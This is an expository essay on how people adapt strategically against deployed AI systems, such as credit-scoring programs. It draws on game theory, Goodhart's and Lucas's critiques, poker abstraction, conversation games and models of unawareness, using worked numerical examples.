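# How people adapt against deployed AI systems, and how agents can anticipate it

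## What it means for people to adapt against a deployed AI system

People who deal repeatedly with an AI system learn how it behaves, and some change their own behavior to get more out of it or to escape it. Economists noticed the same reaction to government policy decades before computer scientists saw it in software. Most of the vocabulary for describing it comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others do. The example of a lender's credit-scoring program is enough to introduce the terms.

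Suppose a bank trains a program on the files of past borrowers to predict which applicants will repay. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) simulates such a bank on a public dataset, using 11 biographic and financial features to predict whether an applicant will run into financial distress within two years. The credit data in *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* (2024) includes one such feature, a person's total balance on credit cards and personal credit lines divided by the total of their credit limits. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes digital credit products that instead score people on how they use their phones, because phone use has predicted repayment in the past.

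Say the program finds that people who use less than 30% of their credit limits mostly repay, and the bank lends to everyone below that line. The program is then an *agent*, an AI system that chooses actions or makes decisions that affect people. Its *policy* is its full rule for what to do in each situation it can recognise; here, the rule is to lend below 30% and refuse above. *Deployment* is when the policy starts to decide real cases. Applicants can then start to learn the policy from refusals, brokers and each other. Each outcome has a *payoff* for each party, a number for how much that party wants it. An applicant's *best response* is the action with the highest payoff for her, given the bank's policy.

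An applicant owes $3,000 on cards with a combined limit of $6,000. Her ratio is 50%, and the bank refuses her. She can lower the ratio to 25% by paying off $1,500 or by persuading the card companies to double her limits, which leaves her debt unchanged. If the loan is worth a few phone calls to her and she would rather keep the $1,500, her best response is to make the calls.

Real people do not compute best responses this precisely. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites recent evidence that people manipulate such systems in ways that differ substantially from the rational model. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) mentions earlier modelling in which users can also copy one another. Best response is an idealisation, useful mainly because it gives a definite prediction to compare with what people do.

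### What counts as adversarial adaptation

The phone calls are an example of *adversarial adaptation*, in which people change their behaviour in response to a deployed agent and benefit at the expense of the agent's goal. The people need not be malicious, and the goal need not be good. For example, an applicant who gets round a crude score that treats her unfairly is adapting adversarially, even though an onlooker may well side with her.

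If debt is part of what makes people default, an applicant who pays off the $1,500 becomes more likely to repay and deserves the better decision. This is *improvement*, because it changes the fact that the bank is trying to judge. *Gaming*, such as getting higher credit limits, changes only what the agent observes. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* makes a similar distinction between applicants who try to improve and applicants who supply false information about their savings or skills. The bank sees 25% whether the applicant paid off debt or raised their credit limits, and has to wait for repayments to tell the difference.

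Random error can also make a score wrong without anyone trying to beat it. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, separates failures caused by noise, such as measurement error, from failures in which another party exploits an optimiser because it knows how the optimiser works. His example of exploitation is an electricity market in which an algorithm sets prices by known criteria. An owner of power plants can time maintenance to move the price, as Enron did, legally. Adaptation differs from noise in that, on average, it shifts behaviour towards whatever the policy rewards, but one person's behaviour may not be enough to tell the two apart. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) describes a field experiment in Kenya in which an app paid participants if it guessed that they were high earners. Participants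 who saw the weights in the decision rule tended to change their phone use in the right direction, but with high variance, and those with only opaque access to the rule often did not even move in the right direction.

Data also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. In a recession, more people lose their jobs and miss payments, whatever program the bank uses. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call such a shift exogenous, and a shift caused by the model's own deployment endogenous. Adversarial adaptation is always endogenous, but many endogenous shifts happen without anyone trying to evade the model. In the paper's banking example, the model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which pushes the applicant into default.

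Finally, people adjust to machines to work with them. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) give examples in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*: writers drift towards the phrases that auto-complete suggests, users of spell-checkers pay less attention to spelling, and habitual users of satellite navigation form weaker mental maps. A writer who accepts a suggested phrase is not gaining at the system's expense, though such habits may well cause trouble later, both for the people and for a system that later learns from text it helped to write.

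### From a fixed environment to a game

Engineers commonly describe an agent's task as a *Markov decision process*. It has sets of states and actions, a rule $P$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R$ for each action in each state, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. For the bank, a state might be the next applicant's file and the loans already outstanding. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total discounted reward, which Trivedi and colleagues write as $J(\pi)$.

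In this description $P$ and $R$ do not depend on $\pi$. The bank may try a strict rule or a lax one, and the same kinds of applicant keep coming through the door with the same ratios. This assumption is what entitles the bank to test a new policy on old files. Trivedi and colleagues point out that deployment breaks it, because other parties observe the policy and respond. They call the result *endogenous non-stationarity*: deploying $\pi$ changes the transition rule or the reward through the adaptations of other parties, so that

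$$P_\pi(s' \mid s,a) \neq P(s' \mid s,a) \quad \text{or} \quad R_\pi(s,a) \neq R(s,a).$$

Other people's reactions help determine the next state the agent faces, and those reactions now depend on the agent. This is best described as a *Markov game*, in which several players each have their own actions, rewards and policies. Unlike a decision process, which has a best policy, a game makes the quality of each policy depend on how the other players respond.

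The cost of treating the game as a fixed environment is what Trivedi and colleagues call the *train-test-deploy gap*,

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi),$$

where the first term is the policy's performance on historical data and the second its performance on the data that arise once people have responded to it.

In an invented example, the bank earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $1,000 on a default. Of 1,000 past applicants, 600 were below the 30% line and 5% of them defaulted, so each loan to this group earned $45 on average. The other 400 were above the line and 20% of them defaulted, so each loan to them lost $120 on average. On the old files, the policy earns 600 × $45, or $27,000. After deployment, 100 of the 400 get their credit limits raised and receive loans. They default as often as before, which costs the bank $12,000. It now earns $15,000, so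 the gap is $12,000. If those 100 people had instead paid down their debts and become as safe as the 600, the bank would have earned $31,500 and the gap would have been minus $4,500. People's responses can therefore make an agent do better than it did in testing, and the $12,000 shortfall in this example comes from gaming.

Trivedi and colleagues also argue for a stronger claim, that the more aggressively an agent exploits a regularity in past data, the faster it brings about the adaptations that make the regularity obsolete. They call this the *self-undermining* property. Formally, a policy with adjustable parameters has this property at a given setting if the adjustment that raises $J_{\text{train}}$ most steeply lowers $J_{\text{deploy}}$.

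The bank can get into this position by doubling the size of every loan. Based on its old files, it would now expect a profit of $54,000. But a larger loan is worth more trouble to obtain, so suppose that 200 people get their limits raised instead of 100. They cost the bank an average of $240 each, or $48,000 in total, which leaves a profit of $6,000, compared with $15,000 from the smaller loans. Doubling would have added $15,000 to the profit if there had still been only 100 gamers, but the extra 100 cost the bank $24,000.

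The formal argument has the same structure. It assumes that the other parties play best responses, that those responses change smoothly with the policy, that the agent's improvement would carry over to deployment if everyone else stayed put, and that other people's adaptations hurt the agent. If the response is then strong enough, the loss from it outweighs the direct gain. The proof is one application of the chain rule, and much of the conclusion is already contained in the last assumption, which fails if people's adaptations help the agent. The result shows that self-undermining can happen and gives sufficient conditions for it, but it doesn't show how common those conditions are. The definition compares two slopes and doesn't involve time, so the mathematics doesn't support the word "faster" in the verbal claim. The paper predicts that the effect will be small for weak systems and grow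 with capability.

Their examples are students who look for ways past software that detects AI-written text, people who word posts to slip through content moderation, and website owners who rework their pages after each change to a search engine's ranking. These illustrate adversarial adaptation to deployed systems, but they do not compare a gentle policy with an aggressive one, so they do not show that the aggressive one fails sooner.

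### Goodhart's and Lucas's observations

The idea is about fifty years old and began in monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit, an experience that Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called "troublesome and at times unhappy". Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had helped estimate equations that related the amount of money people hold to incomes and interest rates. By his account in *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997), his equation broke down within a couple of years. Banks, newly free to compete, raised interest on large deposits so much that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. Similar equations failed in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and the worst failure was almost always in the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as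 its preferred indicator.

Goodhart drew a general rule from this in what he calls a jocular footnote, in a paper for a 1975 conference in Australia. It said that when a government relies on a statistical regularity for control, the regularity will collapse. Goodhart (2006) uses the milder wording that has become standard, that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. "Tend to" is safer because in Britain the equation for the narrow measure of money stayed stable through the same years. The law also covers more than adversarial adaptation. The banks were chasing market share under new rules, and Goodhart does not suggest that they set out to defeat the Bank's indicator. Critics at the time blamed lax policy instead.

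The American economist Robert Lucas gave a reason why such regularities should fail. His 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation* criticises the large statistical models that economists used to compare government policies. Lucas argues that the equations in these models summarise decisions people make based on what they expect to happen. A change of policy changes what it makes sense to expect, so it will also change the equations. One of his examples is the supposed trade-off between inflation and output. Suppose producers see the price of their own good but not prices in general. When their price rises more than they expected, they attribute part of the rise to stronger demand and produce more. While average inflation stays steady, the data show output rising with inflation, and the relationship looks reliable. If a government tries to exploit it by raising inflation permanently, producers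 will come to expect the higher rate, and output will return to its trend.

Lucas thought these models were good short-term forecasters and likely to improve, but he held that their success at forecasting was no evidence that they could compare policies. Similarly, a credit-scoring program's success on files it has not seen before is no evidence that it can compare policies. According to Marcellino and Salmon, some economists accept Lucas's critique almost without question, while many others ignore it.

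His remedy was to estimate how people's behaviour varies with the policy. He thought this feasible only for rules that are announced and understood, because people's responses to unannounced changes are too unsystematic to forecast. Announcing the rule has a drawback for a lender, since the Kenyan participants who saw the rule responded not only more predictably than those who did not, but also more effectively. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* notes that full opacity can harm the institution too.

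In Lucas's model, producers could choose only how much to supply. A Markov game likewise gives each player an *action set*, the list of moves open to them, and the simulated bank in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* lets applicants alter only a chosen subset of their features. Real applicants are not limited to a list. They can borrow a relative's account, hire a broker, or find something that no one at the bank has thought of. Anyone building an agent to anticipate adaptation therefore has to ask what people can do, whether a designer could ever list all of it, and how the agent can allow for their response. Trivedi and colleagues doubt that prediction alone will be enough, because wide deployment creates situations with no precedent in the data, people react to being predicted, and the possible combinations of behaviour multiply too fast to model. How much these difficulties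 matter in practice depends on the method and on what it assumes people can do.

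## Finite action sets in games and the open-ended actions of people

Etessami (2026), in *Algorithmic Game Theory and Applications*, defines a finite game by its players and, for each player, a finite action set and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of actions. The definition in a tutorial by Jiang and Leyton-Brown also includes a function that gives the outcome of each combination of actions. Many definitions include this function in the payoffs, but it is usually the hardest part to write down when the other players are people.

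### What a finite action set guarantees

A player using a *mixed strategy* chooses at random, giving each action a probability. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by switching strategy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. The proof needs finite action sets because a mixed strategy is then a finite list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, such as three numbers for three actions. The possible strategies of all the players together form a closed, bounded and convex region, and expected payoffs change continuously across it. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that a continuous map from such a region to itself has at least one fixed point, which is a point the map doesn't move. Nash's proof uses a map whose fixed points are the equilibria. *Theory Mixed_Nash_Equilibrium*, a computer-checkable version of the proof,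 gives every player the same finite set of actions so that it can apply Brouwer's theorem directly.

Some games with infinitely many actions have no equilibrium. Suppose two people each name a whole number and the larger number wins. Whatever probabilities one of them uses to pick a number, the other can win almost every time by naming a large enough number. They can't both win almost every time, so at least one of them always has a reason to change strategy.

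A player who sticks to an equilibrium strategy may do badly if the others don't stick to theirs. Finite zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, allow a stronger guarantee. Every such game has a *value*. One side has a mixed strategy that keeps its expected loss at or below the value whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has a mixed strategy that wins at least that much in expectation. The limit on the loss holds even if the opponent has read the policy, which matters for a deployed agent because people will learn its policy.

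A finite action set also lets a designer check a fixed policy for the agent by calculating what each of the opponent's actions would earn against it. The highest result is the most the opponent can earn, because a mixture of actions earns only an average of their separate results.

### Two doors and a move nobody listed

A guard protects a building with two doors and can stand at only one of them. If an intruder enters through the unguarded door, the owner loses 10 if it is door A and 5 if it is door B, and the intruder gains the same amount. An intruder who tries the guarded door gains nothing.

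Suppose the guard stands at A with probability $p$. The owner then loses an average of $10(1-p)$ if the intruder tries A and $5p$ if he tries B. If the guard always stands at A, the intruder takes 5 through B. If she tosses a coin, he takes an average of 5 through A. The two losses are equal when $10(1-p) = 5p$, which gives $p = 2/3$ and an average loss of $10/3$ through either door. Any other $p$ raises the loss through one of the doors, so no other mix has a better worst case. The intruder can secure an average of $10/3$ wherever the guard stands by trying A with probability $1/3$.

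One evening the intruder tells the guard that he has come to inspect the alarms, and she opens up. This costs the owner 8 wherever she was standing. The owner's worst case is now

$$\max\{10(1-p),\; 5p,\; 8\} \geq 8 \quad \text{for every } p.$$

The guard can't restore the guarantee by mixing her old actions differently, because talking works equally well at both doors. The theorems still hold, but they apply to the three-move game the intruder is playing, whose value is 8, rather than the two-move game, whose value is $10/3$. To get back to $10/3$, the guard needs a new action, such as leaving the keys with someone outside the building so that talking to her achieves nothing. But the owner has no reason to take away her keys until he realizes that an intruder might talk to her.

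Exploitability, a common test of a policy's quality, can miss the problem entirely. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) defines the *exploitability* of a strategy in a two-player zero-sum game as how much worse it does against a best response than an equilibrium strategy would. In the game with two moves, guarding A two thirds of the time has an exploitability of zero. It is still zero after the intruder learns to talk his way in, because every other mix also loses at least 8. It rises to $8 - 10/3$, or about 4.67, only when the list includes the option of giving up the keys. A score of zero therefore means that the policy is the best of those listed against the listed replies.

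### From chess to open-ended actions

The two doors are a small finite game that anyone can solve by hand. Chess and Go are also finite, and their rules specify every legal move and its effect. A best strategy exists, but no computer can search the whole game to find it. Programs play an approximation instead, which can have weaknesses that the theorem doesn't rule out. People have exploited such weaknesses to beat strong Go programs with odd but legal moves.

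*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) indicates roughly how large a game could be solved in practice about ten years ago. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, where the rules fix the size of every bet, has about $10^{14}$ decision points. A program called Cepheus essentially solved it in 2015, using over 900 years of processor time and 11 terabytes of storage for the strategy. In the no-limit version, players can bet any number of their remaining chips, and the variant used in the main computer competition has over $10^{160}$ decision points.

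In other games the action set is infinite but has a known range. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) studies an attacker who alters an input, such as an image, to change the label a classifier gives it. The attacker may add any change from a fixed set $V$, and the defender adds another change at the same time. The score depends on whether the label has flipped under a simplified formula for the classifier. The changes in $V$ are too many to list, but a list is unnecessary because they all lie within known limits and the formula gives the effect of each.

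The intruder's conversation with the guard is an open-ended action, because the things the intruder could say have neither a list nor a range. This is easy to overlook when the agent observes only a number. In the credit example, the bank sees what share of their credit limits applicants use, which can be anything from 0 to 100%, but the things applicants can do to change that share, such as phoning the card companies, have no such range.

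### Why counting is the wrong test

One might object that the number of things a person can say is also finite. *Conversation Games and a Strategic View of the Turing Test* (Aryan, 2025) defines a *conversation game* as a game of several stages in which every action is an utterance. The players may have private information, they update their beliefs during the conversation, and their payoffs depend on a final outcome that the conversation influences but need not fully determine. Examples include trials, interrogations and negotiations. Aryan points out that all such games are finite, because they have a finite number of stages and each utterance has a finite length. Nash's theorem therefore applies to the intruder's chat with the guard, at least formally.

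Aryan admits that the action set is too large to search exhaustively, but its size can't be the main difficulty. With 26 letters and a space, there are about $10^{160}$ possible messages of 112 characters. No-limit poker has roughly as many decision points, and *DeepStack* (2017) describes a program that plays it at expert level. The rules of poker determine what every bet does to the pot, including bets the programmer never thought about. A complete list of 112-character messages would contain one that gets the guard to open the door, but the list wouldn't show which one. To work out that message's payoff, the owner would have to know how this guard reacts to it from a stranger late at night, and whether she would fall for it twice.

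Conversely, an infinite action set can be harmless. Suppose that instead of doors, the intruder faces a 100-metre fence that he can climb at any point. If the owner knows how the loss at each point depends on where the guard stands, and the loss varies smoothly with both positions, he can divide the fence into short stretches and get as close to the exact solution as he likes. A long list of actions then only adds computing time, because he has the function in Jiang and Leyton-Brown's definition that turns actions into outcomes. Without that function, even a complete list gives no guarantee, because he can't tell which actions would hurt him.

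In current work on dialogue agents, researchers specify part of this function and the agent has to learn the rest. *IB-RL* (2026) models strategic dialogue as a game in which two agents take turns, each utterance is an action, and a separate reward function for each role scores the finished conversation. The scoring is fixed in advance, but the reply to any given utterance is not. *IB-RL* contrasts this with mathematics and coding tasks, since in dialogue the "environment" is another adaptive agent.

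### How people change the game itself

So far the intruder has only added a move. People can also change the other parts of the definition. A refused loan applicant, for example, can forge a payslip, which breaks the link between the facts and what the program observes. She can hire a broker or borrow a relative's good record, which brings in a player whose interests the bank never modelled. She can phone a branch manager who can overrule the program. She can also set up a company and have it apply, so that the bank's file on her no longer counts.

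Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, made a similar complaint about research on fooling image classifiers. Papers that claimed to improve security mostly assumed an attacker who receives a correctly classified image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues asked what real attackers can do and identified five action sets. The narrowest allows only changes that are undetectable next to the original. Another allows visible changes if the image's content survives. Two more let the attacker create an input from scratch, one on the condition that it looks real to a human observer, the other on the condition that it carries some required content, as malware must still do its job. The widest lets the attacker submit anything.

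Their examples show how easily a designer picks the wrong set of actions. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match must evade software that compares the stream with the original. His viewers will accept cropped pictures or a film of a television screen, so he doesn't have to follow the rule that a human must not notice the change. The rule that the change must be small is meaningless when a person wears a mask in front of a camera, because the camera never recorded the face underneath. For a hidden command to a voice assistant, the attacker's constraints depend on whether someone is in the room to become suspicious and whether the device replies aloud.

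Even the widest of the five sets contains only inputs to the classifier. Gilmer and colleagues allow for this by warning that the modelled game may be missing something important about security if an attacker has an easier route to the goal that requires no mistake by the classifier. The branch manager is such a route. Their paper sketches attacks but does not measure how often each occurs, so it supports the claim that the standard game was too narrow but doesn't establish which wider game to use instead.

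### Can a designer close the game by grouping actions?

All of these moves can be written into a larger game once someone has thought of them, which suggests the opposing view that no contest is really open-ended. The designer should sort actions into a few types by their effects instead of listing them one by one.

John Harsanyi, an economist who extended game theory to players with incomplete information, made an early version of the argument in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967). He says that players may not know what outcome their actions produce, how much someone values an outcome, or which strategies someone has. He then reduces ignorance about strategies to ignorance about payoffs. If an opponent can't use a strategy, one can treat it as available but give it a payoff so low that he would never choose it. A player who doesn't know whether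 the opponent has the strategy can then assign probabilities to its possible payoffs.

This works for the guard if the owner has at least considered that an intruder might talk his way in. Suppose he thinks one intruder in ten could do so. For the other nine, he lists talking with a payoff of, say, minus 1,000. Guarding A two thirds of the time is still the best mix, and the expected loss is $0.9 \times 10/3 + 0.1 \times 8$, or 3.8. He can plan for that loss or decide that taking away the keys is worth the trouble.

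Harsanyi builds the list by taking every strategy that any player thinks the opponent might have, adding the strategies that the opponent really has, and assuming that all players know the combined set. He says that this loses no generality, since any remaining doubt can be treated as doubt about payoffs. But an owner who has never thought of talking has no doubts about its payoff. Assuming that the owner knows the full set makes him aware of the option he had missed. Later formal models of unawareness drop this assumption.

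Describing an impossible move as a possible one with a terrible payoff also creates a problem, because an irrational opponent might still make it. Hu and Stuart (2002), in *An epistemic analysis of the Harsanyi transformation*, show that the two descriptions can have different implications when the players don't share a belief in one another's rationality. They also show how a different model of beliefs fixes the problem, so this objection is weaker than the one about unimagined moves.

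A bolder version doesn't describe actions at all. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, consider a buyer and a seller who can't yet say which goods they will want to trade. They may still be able to forecast what a trade could be worth to each of them. Their contract can refer to options by number and payoff, and they fill in the physical details once they know them. The inability to describe future actions then leaves them no worse off, provided that they can put probabilities on their payoffs, both later learn the true situation, and they either rule out renegotiation or are averse to risk. The theorem also requires contracts that treat two situations alike when they differ only in ways that don't affect anyone's preferences. Maskin (2002) restates the result in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* and stresses that other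 obstacles to a complete contract may remain.

An intruder has signed no contract and won't fill in the details truthfully, so the theorem doesn't apply to adversaries, but reasoning from effects partly does. If nothing in the building is worth more than 10, the owner will lose no more than 10 to theft, whether the thief talks his way in, forges a pass or digs a tunnel. This limit holds even for actions the owner hasn't listed, but it is three times the $10/3$ he had hoped for, and it doesn't help him decide where to post the guard. It also depends on a complete list of effects, and it fails if a thief copies the keys and comes back next week. A cap on the size of each loan protects a bank in the same way, provided that one person can't pose as twenty applicants.

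#### What grouping costs in poker

The loss from grouping similar actions can be measured in poker because the rules and legal bets are fully known. The strongest programs that Lisý and Bowling describe solved a smaller version of the game with only a handful of bet sizes, and treated any other bet as the most similar one on the list. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, the list contains bets of half the pot and the whole pot, and the opponent bets 75. The pot now holds 175, but the program proceeds as if it held 150 or 200. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* (2015), about a program's match against top human players, calls this the "off-tree" problem and lists it first among the things to improve.

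Lisý and Bowling built a tester that knows a program's strategy, looks one action ahead and picks the bet that seems most profitable. Its winnings are a lower bound on what a perfect opponent would win. *DeepStack* reports the tester's results against a program that grouped no cards but had a very short list of bets. When the tester kept to the listed bets, it lost about 0.5 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand). When it could choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won about 2.4 big blinds per hand, while the program would have lost only 0.75 by folding every time.

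In the competition programs that Lisý and Bowling tested, grouping similar cards together did more damage than grouping bets. *DeepStack*, which works out its replies during play, did not lose to the tester in any of the settings tried, though its makers say this doesn't prove it flawless. A poker program can recover from a poor grouping because the rules still define what a bet of 75 does, so the program can go back and calculate.

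#### What grouping keeps and loses in conversation

Aryan suggests a similar simplification for conversation. A player could choose among a few broad strategies, such as drawing out contradictions or pressing for details, and consider only utterances that fit the chosen strategy. He also groups outcomes. In what he calls a *verdict game*, a judge reads the conversation after each exchange and either finds for one side or lets it continue, and the payoffs depend on this verdict and on the players' types. The judge has no interests of his own and follows a fixed rule. In the court version, the prosecution gets 1 and the defence gets -1 if the verdict is guilty, and these payoffs are reversed for every other result, so the game is zero-sum.

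A player can fill in the missing outcome function by simulating the judge. Aryan had the language model GPT-4o play the prosecutor, the suspect and the judge in an invented murder case. One prosecutor asked the first question the model produced. The other ran ten simulated conversations and asked the question most likely to convince the judge. In 100 trials each, the simple prosecutor won 27% and the searching one 64%. The searching prosecutor also used far more computation, and the judge had instructions to lean towards guilt if the suspect was vague about the witnesses who saw him, a bias that a search can find. The result shows that looking ahead helps when a player can simulate whoever decides. With a human judge, the simulation would have to predict that person's decisions correctly.

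The verdict game represents the order of turns and who wins. It leaves out anything that doesn't reach the judge through the transcript, such as a bribe to a witness, and Aryan says it works less well when judges ask their own questions. Neither side's payoff depends on whether the suspect committed the crime.

Other researchers sort the utterances themselves. *METRO* (2026) derives its types from transcripts of skilled persuaders and bargainers. A language model judges whether each turn made things better or worse and rewrites it as a reusable principle that begins with "When", and the method then groups these principles. The types reflect what experts do, which is an advantage over a designer's guesses, but a trick that nobody in the transcripts used won't have a type. *M3-BENCH* (2026), which evaluates how AI agents behave in games, assigns every message to exactly one of 15 fixed types.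 One type, described as "non-strategic", covers remarks about the rules or structure of the game. That may be adequate for scoring messages, but a guard who ignored such remarks could be fooled by an intruder who began with "the owner has changed the rules tonight". Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) also sort free text into a finite set in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, and they acknowledge that opponents can exploit an agent with utterances outside the set it has mastered.

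Designers might not need to do the grouping by hand if language models could turn a description of a situation into a game. In *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, Deng, Wang and Savani (2025) had models turn written descriptions into game trees, which show who moves when, what each player knows and what everyone gets at the end. GPT-4o produced a correct tree for each of the 18 games in at least one of five attempts, and all five attempts were correct for 11 games (one total in the paper is 12, but the individual results add up to 11). It got the largest game, a tiny version of poker with 25 decision points, right in two of its five attempts. The method also handled all 112 descriptions in a second collection, most of which retell five classic games as various real-life situations, so it can evidently recognise the same simple structure when the story changes.

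These results are for older models on small games, and newer models may well do better. The larger limitation is that a tree counted as correct if it was consistent with its description, which Deng and colleagues checked by hand. They note that one description can fit many games, even infinitely many if it leaves the payoffs vague. A perfect translation of the two-door story would still give $10/3$, because the story doesn't include talking. Deng and colleagues also cite work by Daskalakis and others in which a language model adds choices that the characters in a story could have made but didn't. This puts new moves in the tree, but someone still has to specify what each would lead to.

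## Reasoning about actions nobody has listed

The owner of the building with two doors could plan for an intruder who talks his way in once he gave this a one-in-ten chance. To use probability, a person lists the possibilities and divides 100% among them. When evidence rules some out, he removes them and scales up the rest until they total 100% again. No step adds a possibility to the list, so an owner who has never thought of an intruder talking his way in can't arrive at one in ten by watching the doors more carefully.

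Never having thought of an action is different from giving it a probability of zero. An owner who gives zero probability to a helicopter landing on the roof has considered it and would bet heavily against it, while an owner who has never thought of a thief talking to the guard has no view about it. If a friend asks him whether a thief could do that, he may say "of course" and change his plans that evening, although he has learned no new fact about thieves.

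The owner is *uncertain* if he wonders whether tonight's intruder will try talking. He is *unaware* if talking has not occurred to him, and then he doesn't notice that he has missed anything. Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, describe unawareness as a lack of conception rather than just a lack of information. An owner with *awareness of unawareness* suspects that thieves know some trick he doesn't, but can't say what it is. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, also separates unawareness from *ambiguity*, where a person can name the possibilities but can't put probabilities on them. He uses *learning* to mean ruling out possibilities and *discovery* to mean becoming aware of new ones.

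### A separate game for each view

In Harsanyi's construction, all the players share one list of moves. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) lets the lists differ. It starts with the *modeller's game*, which contains every move and every payoff, and records which sequences of moves each player is aware of whenever she has to move. It then adds a *subjective game* for every view a player might hold, containing only the moves in that view. A player's view of another player's view also needs its own game. A rule connects the games by specifying, for every point in every game, which game the player who moves there believes she is playing. Among other conditions, the rule requires that players remember moves they once knew and, in the basic version, that no player credits another with knowing a move she hasn't thought of herself.

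In a small invented game, a bank can have its staff decide applications by hand or leave them to its credit-scoring program. The designers have thought of two things a refused applicant might do, but she has a third option.

| What happens | Payoff to bank | Payoff to applicant | In the bank's game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide by hand | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Program decides, applicant gives up | 5 | 0 | Yes |
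| Program decides, applicant pays off debt | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| Program decides, applicant gets her limits raised | −4 | 4 | No |

In the game the bank sees, the program earns the bank at least 5 and the staff earn it 3, so the program is the right choice whatever the applicant does. In the modeller's game, the applicant gets her limits raised and the bank ends up with −4, 7 less than it would have earned with the staff. The bank made no error of reasoning and would have made the same choice with unlimited computing power.

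An ordinary Nash equilibrium doesn't fit this situation, because the bank can't respond to a move it can't conceive of. Halpern and Rêgo therefore give each player a separate strategy for every game that she might take to be the real one. They treat the player who believes in game $\Gamma'$ as a different person from the same player after she has discovered more moves. In a *generalised Nash equilibrium*, each of these versions does as well as she can in the game she believes in:

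$$EU_{i,\Gamma'}(\sigma^*) \;\geq\; EU_{i,\Gamma'}(\sigma^*_{-(i,\Gamma')},\, \sigma) \quad \text{for every alternative strategy } \sigma.$$

Here $EU_{i,\Gamma'}$ is the expected payoff of player $i$ in game $\Gamma'$, $\sigma^*$ is the full collection of strategies, and the right-hand side changes only the strategy that $i$ uses when she believes the game is $\Gamma'$. In the example, the bank uses the program, the applicant the bank imagines pays off her debt, and the real applicant gets her limits raised. Each of the three does best in the game that player believes is being played, so these strategies form a generalised equilibrium.

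Halpern and Rêgo prove that every game of this kind has a generalised equilibrium. They turn each pair of a player and a believed game into a separate player, let chance pick one of the games at the start, and give each new player a payoff only when chance picks the game that player believes in. This produces an ordinary game whose Nash equilibria correspond exactly to the generalised equilibria of the original. The theorem shows that everyone's behaviour can be consistent with what they believe, but it doesn't limit how much a player can lose in the real game. In a finite zero-sum game, a player can guarantee at least the game's value against any move on the list. The bank's −4 is an equilibrium payoff that carries no such guarantee.

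People also have to guess what others are aware of. In Halpern and Rêgo's example, player A can stop the game, which gives each player a payoff of 1, or hand the move to player B. B has one move that gives A nothing and B 2, and another that gives A 2 and B 3. B will use the better move if he knows about it, but A thinks there is a probability $p$ that he doesn't. Handing over the move is then worth $2(1-p)$ to A, so she does it if $p$ is below one half and otherwise stops. If she stops when B does know the better move, each player gets 1, whereas A would have got 2 and B 3. Applicants face a similar question when they decide whether a trick is worth the effort, since it will fail if the bank has already thought of it.

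Anyone who deploys a policy may have to rewrite it after discovering new actions. A strategy in an ordinary game is a complete plan, so a player could write it down as a computer program and leave. Rêgo and Halpern (2007), in *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, point out that a player whose awareness may grow can't do this, because she has to write a new program once she discovers new moves. She also has a harder time making a believable threat by putting it into a program, because the others know that she may rewrite it.

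### What play reveals

If the bank plays the same game next year, it will have its staff decide by hand, because it has seen what applicants can do. Schipper objects to calling the first year's behaviour an equilibrium because it can't last. Economists usually think of an equilibrium as the point where learning has stopped, but here, after one round, the bank no longer holds the view of the game that made its behaviour sensible.

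He illustrates this with a principal who can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent, meaning someone who acts on her behalf. She knows of two actions the agent could take, and delegating looks better to her than doing the job herself in either case. The agent also has a third action, which she hasn't thought of and which is best for him. She delegates, he takes the third action, and he gets 10 while she gets nothing. In the next round she is aware of the third action and does the job herself. She continues to do so because there is nothing left to discover.

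Schipper builds a general process from such rounds. In each round, the players choose strategies that make sense given what they are aware of and their expectation that the others will act sensibly too. Any player who discovers a new move adds it to her view of the game. The next round starts from these updated views, with the same physical moves and payoffs. Since awareness only grows and a finite game allows only finitely many views, the process has to settle. Schipper calls the game it settles on *self-confirming*, because playing it no longer surprises the players.

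A game can settle while some players are still unaware of important moves. Schipper extends the delegation example by giving the principal an extra action, which she can take only if the agent has first made a particular choice. The agent doesn't know about the extra action, and his secret third action looks better to him than that choice. So he never makes that choice and never learns what she could have done, though the combination would have given both of them their best outcome. The principal would like to tell him, but she can't under the rules of this game.

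Which of the two moves stays hidden can also depend on a single mistake. If the agent once made that choice by mistake, he would discover the principal's extra action and from then on have no reason to use his secret one, so the principal would never learn of it.

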